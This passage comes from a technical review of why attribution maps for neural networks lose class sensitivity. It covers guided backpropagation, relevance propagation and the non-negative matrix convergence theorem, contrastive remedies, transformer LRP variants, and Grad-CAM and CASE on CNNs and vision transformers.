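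Deconvolution has the same effect only with max-pooling. An active neuron has a larger value than an inactive one in the same pooling window, so max-pooling usually selects an active neuron. Sending the signal back only to selected neurons is almost the same as applying the forward mask, which deconvolution otherwise lacks. The two aren't identical, because max-pooling still selects a neuron when every neuron in the window is inactive, and active neurons that aren't selected receive no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this difference may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution's pictures. When they added max-pooling to their random network, deconvolution's output changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' finding that deconvolution failed in a network without pooling.

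Nie and colleagues showed that the argument for a shallow network carries over to a deep random network, because the signal arriving just above the first layer still behaves approximately like independent draws with mean 0. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the cat in the input image in fine detail, while the plain gradient gave noise.

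### What training changes

Training gives filters preferred directions, so the theorem no longer applies directly. Nie and colleagues extended it with a less formal two-step argument.

Trained filters respond to only some kinds of image patch. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the picture. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, including much of the background, leaving a partial copy of the photograph. Which patches remain depends on what the network has learned, not on the class the user selects.

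The second step concerns the fully connected layers near the output. If every neuron in the first of these layers sends back nearly the same picture, any average of those pictures with positive weights also looks nearly the same, and choosing another class only changes the weights. As evidence that the pictures are nearly the same, Nie and colleagues showed that two randomly chosen neurons in this layer have similar histograms of incoming weights.

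That evidence is weak, since two neurons with identical histograms can have their large weights on different inputs. A separate experiment supports the conclusion better. It used a VGG-16 with trained weights in the convolutional layers and random weights in the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores. The guided backpropagation picture was almost the same as in the fully trained network.

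This explanation applies only to methods with a backward ReLU. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the same symptom in several other methods to repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices, which gradually erases the starting signal.

### Ten thousand photographs and a panda

Nie and colleagues also ran a query-swap test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose two classes at random, made a map for each class, and measured the L2 distance between the maps. They averaged the distances for each method, in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

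The small distances are good evidence that guided backpropagation and deconvolution mostly ignore the class. The large distances are harder to interpret, because noise alone can produce them. The plain gradient also had a large distance in the random network, which has learned no classes and where, by the paper's theorem, the gradient map is noise.

Their other test used an adversarial example, a picture with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They altered a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient's map changed substantially, but the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution stayed almost the same, so those two methods couldn't explain why the answer had changed.

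Nie and colleagues took this as further confirmation that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the decision. But the input image, the masks and the class all changed, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the class. A useful control would be an equally small random change to the image that leaves the label at "panda". If the gradient map changed just as much, the new class could not be the reason it changed in the original test.

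### Does the plain gradient depend on the class?

The two papers agree about deconvolution and guided backpropagation but disagree about the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gradient's response depends only very weakly on the selected class neuron. Nie and colleagues called it very sensitive to the class, and even cited Mahendran and Vedaldi among the earlier work that had found this.

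| | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
| What replaced the top neuron or class | A random neuron; a random positive mixture | Randomly chosen classes |
| Photographs | One in the main text, more in a supplement | A few by eye; 10,000 by distance, between two random classes |
| Comparison | By eye | By eye and by L2 distance |
| Finding for the plain gradient | Barely changes | Changes greatly |

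Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the maps were compared. Gradient maps are speckled, so two of them can look alike but be far apart in L2 distance. Maps drawn from absolute values would also hide any difference in sign, such as the one between A and B in the two-pixel example.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Nie and colleagues also saw large changes by eye in the maps of a tabby cat. The networks may differ as well. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies the shift rule for logits to gradients. Adding the same function of the picture to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the network's probabilities. Depending on the size of this shared part, AlexNet and VGG-16 could give opposite results even if they used the same evidence to choose between classes.

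Mahendran and Vedaldi's random mixture is especially prone to this problem. The gradient of a mixture of logits is the same mixture of their gradients, so mixing many classes preserves what the gradients share and averages out much of what is specific to each class. A better test would first subtract the average gradient over all classes from each map, then compare the maps on the same network in two ways. Comparing them pixel by pixel with signs would show whether the fine detail depends on the class. Comparing them after taking absolute values and blurring would show whether the highlighted region depends on it too.

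The evidence so far suggests that individual pixel values in the plain gradient change with the class, and change more than they do in guided backpropagation and deconvolution. The correlations Li and colleagues measured are consistent with this. Neither paper shows that the region a user would notice reliably moves to the object the user asked about.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use guided backpropagation. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity to score how relevant each part is to a chosen class. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome is a condition in which the heart has an extra electrical pathway. Results from photographs may not carry over to these recordings, but a reader would need to compare the relevance maps for two classes on the same recording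 before treating either map as evidence for a particular diagnosis.

Recent surveys also warn about these methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairly high-resolution heat maps as the main strength of both, but adds that they don't distinguish between classes. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the randomization results that a guided backpropagation map can't, by itself, support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

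Zheng and colleagues found a use for the map that doesn't require it to change with the class. They treat the map as a partial copy of the picture that contains the information the network used, feed it back into the network, and measure how much the evidence for the original decision changes. In tests with small photographs, the network was right more often when the copy was enough to preserve its decision.

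## Why does relevance propagation lose track of the class?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class's logit among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that one, and so on down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and it now has several versions. None uses the backward ReLU that makes guided backpropagation insensitive to the class, but one of the most widely used versions still gives nearly the same map for every class.

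Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tried this version on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made a map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" both covered both animals.

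### Dividing a neuron's relevance

Let xᵢ be the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ its weight in neuron j of the layer above. Its contribution to neuron j is then zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, two common rules for the relevance of neuron i are:

- z rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ
- z⁺ rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here z⁺ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Under both rules, the shares that a neuron passes down add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the logit, ignoring biases. This property is called conservation.

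In the cat and dog classifier from earlier, fur, whiskers and branch contributed 4, 2 and −1 to the cat logit of 5. The z rule returns those numbers. The z⁺ rule ignores the branch and splits the 5 in the ratio 4 to 2, which gives 3.33, 1.67 and 0. For the dog, with contributions of 2, 1 and −4 and a logit of −1, the z⁺ rule gives −0.67, −0.33 and 0. The two z⁺ maps differ only in size and sign.

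That match occurs only because fur and whiskers happen to contribute in the same ratio to both classes. In a deep network, a match can occur even when the ratios differ.

Excitation backpropagation uses the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition uses it in every layer except the first, where the inputs are pixels. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) also applies the rule in every layer but the first, and treats the result as the relevance for a specific class.

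### How a long product erases the class

Passing relevance down one layer with the z⁺ rule multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column holds the shares of one neuron's relevance that go to the neurons in the layer below. The final map is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels and v is the starting vector. The matrices are the same for every class, so the chosen class affects the map only through v.

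Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that the matrix is always

M = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]].

The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6 to the same two neurons. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first upper neuron, and class B starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Gap on the first neuron |
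|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The difference between the classes starts as (1, −1). Multiplying it by M gives (0.7 − 0.4, 0.3 − 0.6), which is 0.3 · (1, −1). Each layer therefore multiplies the difference by 0.3, and after five layers it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, of its original size. The splits for both classes approach (4/7, 3/7), the only split that M leaves unchanged.

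For any two-neuron matrix with columns (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), each layer multiplies the gap by a − b. If the matrix has no negative entries, a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't grow. It keeps its full size only if one column is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), which means the two neurons share no inputs. With negative entries, a could be 1.4 and b −0.8, and the gap would more than double at each layer. A rule that keeps negative contributions can therefore preserve the difference between classes.

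Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. It concerns a sequence of matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that meets these conditions:

- no matrix has a negative entry or a column of zeros;
- the matrices don't grow without bound in size;
- they approach a limit;
- the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other.

The product of the matrices then approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c times the number γᵀv. The class can therefore change only the map's brightness and sign, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in brightness.

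The proof uses the angles between the columns of the product. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old columns, with no negative weights, so it lies between them and the widest angle can't increase. Sixt and colleagues showed that this angle shrinks to zero unless the limit is one of the excluded cases. Two columns without negative entries are at right angles only if no position is non-zero in both, as with the two neurons that share no inputs.

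A real network has a limited number of layers, and the theorem doesn't give the speed of convergence. Sixt and colleagues estimated this speed by multiplying random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Products of matrices without negative entries converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns were the same to within rounding error.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly than this simulation suggests. A 3 × 3 filter mixes only neighbouring positions, so two distant parts of the picture share no inputs until the signal has passed through many layers. With 1 × 1 filters, each position converges separately.

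### Random classes and random vectors

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They used 200 validation pictures. Their random-logit test used SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The methods they expected to converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

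The model-randomization test split the methods into the same two groups. While running it, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used for guided backpropagation. The bug had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random.

"When Explanations Lie" introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to find where in the network the class disappears. CSC replaces the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, propagates both down through the network, and computes the cosine similarity between them at each layer. Random vectors with many entries start almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. If the product of the matrices that propagate relevance through the layers has rank 1, the two vectors end up on the same line.

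| Method | How it passes relevance back | Result on CSC |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule | Positive contributions only | Among the fastest to converge |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Positive shares times 2, minus negative shares | Converges |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Positive shares times 5, minus negative shares times 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, but its maps are noisy |
| PatternNet | Replaces the weights with estimates of the signal in the data | Among the fastest to converge |
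| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weights by those estimates | Converges more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Drops negative signals at each ReLU | Converges |
| z rule | Keeps positive and negative contributions | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Lets positive and negative relevance mix | Does not converge |

Most of the converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity that high differ by less than 0.15 per cent of their length.

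The theorem covers only some of these methods. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution aren't products of fixed matrices, and Sixt and colleagues had no proof for PatternAttribution. The α = 2 version also shows that having some negative entries doesn't always prevent convergence.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed CSC separately at each position in the picture. A score near 1 shows that the mix of features at a position no longer depends on the starting vector, but the starting vector could still affect how bright one position is relative to another. The random-logit test compares complete maps, so it is better evidence that the whole map does not depend on the class.

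DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the mechanism. It compares each activation with its value for a reference picture, such as a blank or blurred one, and keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight joins the positive total, so the two totals mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

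The reason the z rule doesn't converge is simpler. In a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. But it also has the gradient's noise, which may account for some of the difference between its maps.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one. Common test pictures also contain a single kind of object. In some applications the failure may do little harm. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and local features in a brain scan are enough to predict the diagnosis.

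### Subtracting what the maps share

The plain gradient uses the same ReLU masks and pooling switches as relevance propagation, yet its maps change with the class. Sixt and colleagues therefore rejected an earlier explanation by Gu and colleagues, which blamed the masks and switches. Gu and colleagues had argued that the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the user picks, so the maps must show the same pattern. But masks and switches can only determine which pixels receive no relevance, not how relevance is divided among the rest.

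Gu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive LRP, doesn't depend on their diagnosis. It makes a second map for an opposite concept, such as "not zebra", subtracts it from the first map and sets negative values to zero. They tried two versions of the opposite concept. One spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer. Both maps start from the same score, so conservation gives them the same total and they can be subtracted without rescaling.

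In the two-neuron example, subtracting class B's map from class A's after five layers leaves (0.0024, −0.0024). Dropping the negative value and rescaling gives (1, 0), and the same steps for class B give (0, 1). These contrastive maps don't overlap, although the original maps shared 99.8 per cent of their relevance.

In photographs of zebras and elephants, contrastive LRP marked only the animal the researchers asked about. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes the method as a way to make LRP's maps specific to a class.

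Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes a similar subtraction in the last layer, and it did well in the query-swap tests described earlier. But those tests measured correlation, which ignores the size of the values, so they can't show how little of the original relevance is left after the subtraction.

Sixt and colleagues accept that both methods are more sensitive to the class, but reply that the underlying convergence continues. They argue that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become insensitive to the class again with more fully connected layers.

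Rescaling can enlarge any difference between classes, however small, but rounding errors would eventually exceed a very small difference. A more serious problem is that the differences themselves can converge. If every layer has the same matrix, the part of the difference that shrinks most slowly comes to dominate, so the contrast between any two classes will usually approach one fixed pattern or its negative. After enough layers, contrastive maps for a hundred classes could all look like one of two pictures.

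Gu and colleagues' results suggest that VGG16 is not deep enough for this to happen. They used a photograph of a toy shop to make contrastive maps for eight neurons in its first fully connected layer. The maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla, a monkey and a panda, and only the last two neurons had similar maps. When they covered a 9 × 9 patch at the brightest point of each map with average pixel values, the matching neuron often lost more activation than the other seven.

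This is good evidence because it checks the maps against the network's behaviour. However, relevance from these neurons passes only through convolutional layers, where convergence is slower, while relevance from a class has to pass through the fully connected layers first.

Their larger test is less informative because it used only one class per picture, so a method doesn't score worse for ignoring the class. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, they covered the brightest point of the map for the correct class and measured how far that class's score fell. With VGG16, the average fall was 0.37 for LRP, 0.38 and 0.39 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.45 for guided backpropagation.

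Another remedy uses the z rule in the fully connected layers and an α–β rule in the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported in 2019 that this combination improved class sensitivity. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising VGG-16 changed the resulting maps, but mainly by making some regions brighter or darker. The fine detail within each region stayed the same. The combination worked less well on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few filters are enough to mix most of the picture.

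This remedy moves the bright region from one animal to the other, which may be enough for a user who wants to know whether the "cat" score came from the cat or the dog. The map still doesn't show which features of the cat mattered, because its fine detail doesn't depend on the class.

### Is the map just drawn towards the picture?

Zheng and colleagues object that the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't cover guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation produces maps much like those from the z⁺ rule. They explain both methods with one idea, the negative filtering rule. A method follows this rule if it blocks some connections as it passes relevance down to the layer below, and this increases the dot product between the relevance and that layer's activations. They prove that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both do this.

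Such a rule approximately copies the picture in a network with one random hidden layer, for the reasons given in the previous section. For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues proved that this copying can build up from layer to layer. If the relevance in a hidden layer already points in the same direction as that layer's activations, the final map will be at least as close to the picture as if the relevance were random. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random weights but less true of trained ones.

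A test of this idea started with the plain gradient in VGG16 and replaced its rule with one of the filtering rules, one layer at a time from the top. The cosine similarity between the map and the picture rose with the number of layers replaced, and was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

They also looked for a case where the two theories disagree. They read Sixt and colleagues' theorem as predicting that no change to the upper weights can alter the map. Under their own theory, random weights leave the map unchanged because the relevance can still line up with the activations, but a change that disrupts this alignment should alter the map. So they deleted weights instead of randomising them. In the fully connected layers, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons, and in the convolutional layers, only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their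 content, which the researchers count as a success for their theory.

The result is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues than it appears. Their theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns with nothing in common, and deleting nearly all the weights makes both more likely. Convergence in convolutional layers is also partly local, so cutting off most of a layer's inputs could darken whole regions of the map even if the theorem is right.

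In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues sent back either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of its positive activations. Both gave the same map when sent back from the upper layers. Zheng and colleagues used this as evidence against Binder and colleagues' suggestion that large activations explain the insensitivity. But Sixt and colleagues would also predict this result for the z⁺ rule, since different starting vectors should lead to the same map.

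The two theories are compatible and mostly explain different things. The matrix theorem explains why maps for two classes resemble each other, and alignment explains why they also resemble the picture. Zheng and colleagues found that maps resemble the picture much less when the random weights are drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve. Changing the class in such a network could separate the two effects. The matrix theorem predicts that the z⁺ maps for the two classes will still match, even if neither looks like the picture. If they don't match, alignment would be the better explanation. Zheng and colleagues did not change the class in any of the three experiments they used to compare theories.

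### Relevance propagation in transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, but much recent work on LRP concerns transformers, the networks used in today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are square patches in the case of an image, and passes information between them using a mechanism called attention.

Transformer versions of LRP differ so much that a result for one may not hold for another. For example, some early implementations didn't pass relevance through the fully connected blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

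*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of relevance propagation that other researchers now build on. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses its rules to score tokens in models that handle both text and images. For language models, AttnLRP applies the ε rule, which is the z rule with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The ε rule keeps negative contributions, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes ε-LRP as the input multiplied by a slightly altered gradient, which also makes ε-LRP closer to the z rule than to the z⁺ rule.

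Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε rule gave noisy maps for image transformers, so they used the γ rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. The cat neuron from earlier, with contributions of 4, 2 and −1, shows how γ changes the share that each feature receives.

| γ | Fur | Whiskers | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (z rule) | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
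| 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Infinite (z⁺ rule) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The γ rule therefore ranges from preserving the class to tending to erase it, depending on the value of γ. Achtibat and colleagues had a good reason to raise γ above zero. They removed patches from pictures in order of relevance and measured how well the order predicted the effect on the model. Switching an earlier version of LRP from the ε rule to the γ rule raised its score on the image transformer ViT-B-16 from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored 6.19. They say γ needs tuning for each model and dataset. If researchers tune it only on the predicted class, they could choose a value that gives clean maps but makes the maps for different classes more alike.

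It is hard to predict how strong this effect would be in transformers. Attention can mix all the patches in a single layer, which should speed up convergence compared with small filters. But transformers have connections that carry a signal past each block unchanged, which should slow convergence.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) extended AttnLRP to positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position. Their method adds the relevance of a token's position to that of its content, keeping only the positive values. This happens after the backward pass, so it doesn't cause the layer-by-layer convergence, but dropping the negative values hides evidence against the class.

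The main experiments in these two papers don't include a class-swap test. Bakish and colleagues report separate results for the predicted class and the correct class when they remove patches. But these are averages over many pictures, and when the model classifies a picture correctly, the two classes are the same. Achtibat and colleagues traced the word "Arctic" to one neuron after a prompt about ice bears, and "sweets" to another after a prompt about children and sugar. Because the prompt changed along with the word, finding different neurons doesn't show that the method responds to the word. Switching off the first neuron and amplifying the second did make the model place ice bears in a candy store, which shows that the neurons affect the output.

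Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, evaluated their method, GradSkip, by adding and removing patches and by locating and outlining objects. GradSkip computes its attention weights partly from the gradients for the chosen class, so the class affects every layer and not just the starting vector. One might still expect it to converge, because it starts from absolute values and its attention weights are non-negative. We can't tell from the theorem whether its maps change with the class.

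A direct test wouldn't take much compute, because AttnLRP needs little more than one backward pass per map. Researchers could take pictures with two objects, make a map for each object at several values of γ, and compare the two maps at each value. If the maps grow more alike as γ rises, the setting that removes the noise also removes information about the class.

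## Do Grad-CAM and attention maps change with the class or the question?

Grad-CAM stops at one of the network's last layers instead of going down to the pixels, so it avoids the long chain of multiplications that makes relevance propagation lose information about the class. It can still give two classes nearly the same map, for a different reason. Attention maps show where a transformer gathers information from. Some of them can't depend on the class, and others change with the user's question only in some layers.

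### One weight per channel

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of channels, one per filter. Each channel is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly its filter responded at each position in the picture. Let Aₖ(u) be the activation of channel k at position u, N the number of positions, and S(c) the logit of class c. The Grad-CAM formula, which Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, has two steps:

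- weight of channel k: αₖ(c) = (1/N) Σᵤ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(u)
- map at position u: max(Σₖ αₖ(c) · Aₖ(u), 0)

In Grad-CAM, the class affects only the channel weights, and each channel has one weight for the whole picture. Suppose all the channels respond in the same places, so that Aₖ(u) = sₖ · B(u) for one non-negative pattern B. The map for class c is then B(u) multiplied by a single number, max(Σₖ αₖ(c) · sₖ, 0). After rescaling, the map for every class is either B or blank.

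Real channels overlap only partly. Suppose a network has one channel for a dog's coat and another for its face, with weights of 4 and 3 for "terrier" and 3 and 4 for "poodle".

| | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat channel | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Face channel | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map for terrier | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map for poodle | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Both maps are brightest on the head and blank on the background, although the head favours "poodle" and the body favours "terrier".

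Rebuffi and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why Grad-CAM fails in the earlier layers of VGG16. The channels there respond to both dogs and cats, so a single weight per channel can't separate the two animals. Averaging the gradient over positions causes this limitation, but Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that it also steadies the gradients, which at single positions are so sensitive that a small change in activation can greatly distort the map.

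In some networks, averaging the gradient over positions loses no information. ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and then computes the logits with one linear layer, so each channel's gradient is already the same at every position. The Grad-CAM values at the last layer before this step, with negative values kept, add up to the logit apart from a constant. In the example they add up to 18 for "terrier" and 17 for "poodle". Two similar maps can therefore be correct in such a network when both logits depend on the same places.

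### The two likeliest classes

Williamson and colleagues tested how often this happens by measuring the overlap between the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for a picture's two most likely classes. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly.

The CASE paper compares its method with Grad-CAM and four Grad-CAM variants, which differ mainly in how they set the weights. AblationCAM removes each channel and records how far the score falls, while ScoreCAM records the score for a picture masked by the channel. LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each position, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher derivatives to give some positions more influence on a channel's weight.

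For each combination of method and network, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test was used to check whether the data ruled out a median overlap of half or more (p < 0.05). The last column shows the results of the same test on DenseNet-201 with maps from a later layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
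| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

With CASE and the last column excluded, the test ruled out a median of half or more in 10 of 20 cases. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many widely used methods give nearly identical explanations whatever the class, but the test cannot show this.

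A high p-value usually means only that the data are inconclusive, as with Grad-CAM's 0.87 on ConvNeXt. The p-values of 1 are more informative because the test is one-sided. A test in the opposite direction would almost certainly have found a median overlap above half. The typical overlap on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 was therefore probably more than half for most methods, far above the 5 per cent expected from two random selections. But maps that share 60 per cent of their brightest pixels aren't nearly identical. A tiny p-value doesn't show that a method separates classes well either, since several hundred pictures with a median overlap of 45 per cent could produce one.

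The maps are also coarse. Jalwana and colleagues calculate that when Grad-CAM enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of ResNet's last layer to 224 × 224 pixels, interpolation supplies 99.9 per cent of the values. Five per cent of the picture is about two and a half of the 49 grid cells, so the overlap depends mostly on whether the two maps peak in the same place.

Maps for the two most likely classes should often overlap, because those classes are often rival names for the same object. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but their test pools all pairs. Reporting the overlap separately for similar and dissimilar pairs would show how much of it comes from shared evidence. Grad-CAM does respond to the class when the classes are far apart, as shown by the negative correlations between its maps for the highest-ranked and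 lowest-ranked classes.

### DenseNet and the choice of layer

DenseNet-201 was the only network on which every method passed, but this held only at the final convolutional layer. Williamson and colleagues got the same result there when they retrained the network on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds. When they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed.

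They explain this by saying that the convolutional layer is sparse and selective. Fewer than 20 of its channels are active for a typical class, against several hundred in the layers they used in the other networks. But each convolutional layer in this part of DenseNet-201 adds only 32 channels to those it receives, so fewer than 20 active channels isn't especially sparse. Maps from this layer also leave out more than 98 per cent of the 1,920 channels the classifier uses, so they may differ between classes because they show a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. The later layer includes all the channels, and its maps showed the usual overlap between classes.

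### Removing what rival classes share

CASE tries to keep only the evidence that sets a class apart. It takes the gradient g for the chosen class and the average gradient h of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part of g that points along h:

g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

The map uses g′ in place of g. In the terrier example, with one rival class, g is (4, 3) and h is (3, 4). Then g · h is 24 and ‖h‖² is 25, so g′ = g − (24/25)h = (1.12, −0.84). The new terrier map is 0 on the head and 2.24 on the body, and the new poodle map is 1.40 on the head and 0 on the body. The maps no longer overlap, and each correctly marks the part that favours its breed.

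However, CASE would separate the maps whether or not the difference mattered to the network. If two classes are each other's only rival, the cosine similarity of their gradients simply changes sign. Here it goes from 0.96 to −0.96, so gradients that were more alike become more opposed. With three rivals the reversal is only approximate, but Williamson and colleagues found little difference between using 1, 3, 5 and 10. Low overlap between CASE's maps is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

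The subtraction may leave almost nothing, which rescaling would then enlarge to fill the map. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the remaining gradient was less than a ten-thousandth as long as the original. But a remainder of 1 per cent would have passed, and the published check doesn't show how common such remainders are.

A second experiment removed the brightest 5 per cent of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for AblationCAM and LayerCAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG-19, ScoreCAM (0.147) and LayerCAM (0.154) produced significantly larger falls than CASE (0.132). The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that did better than CASE there, but its table shows a fall of only 0.102 for Grad-CAM++,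 significantly less than for CASE.

The weaker result on VGG-19 isn't necessarily a fault. In the terrier example, covering the head lowers the "terrier" score by 10 of its 18 points, and covering the body lowers it by only 8. Yet the body, not the head, puts "terrier" ahead of "poodle". Williamson and colleagues make a similar point, that shared regions can matter more to the network's confidence than distinctive ones. A fairer experiment for CASE would measure how removing pixels changes the gap between the two classes' scores.

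### Grad-CAM without channels

Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, so applying Grad-CAM to one means choosing a substitute, such as the attention weights or the patch tokens at one of several points in each block. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions for one standard model, ViT-B/16, and show that different versions can give very different maps for the same picture and class. Some maps highlight the object, and others look almost like negatives of those maps.

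Their audit covered 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified an adaptation or cited one they had used. If a paper doesn't specify which version it used, a reader can't repeat the map for a second class. The DenseNet result suggests that whether the map changes with the class could also depend on the version.

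Grad-CAM gives a blank map for every class when it is applied to the output of ViT-B/16's last block. The model adds a classification token to the patches and computes the class scores from that token alone. After the last block, the patch tokens can't affect any score, so their gradient is zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, avoids this by taking the map from the start of the last block.

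They also found that Grad-CAM++ is unstable on ViT-B/16. They measured how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. In a rerun on 100 pictures, the median score was 2.0, but the worst was 523. So, as with noisy maps, a difference between Grad-CAM++ maps for two classes is poor evidence that the maps depend on the class.

### Attention rollout has no class term

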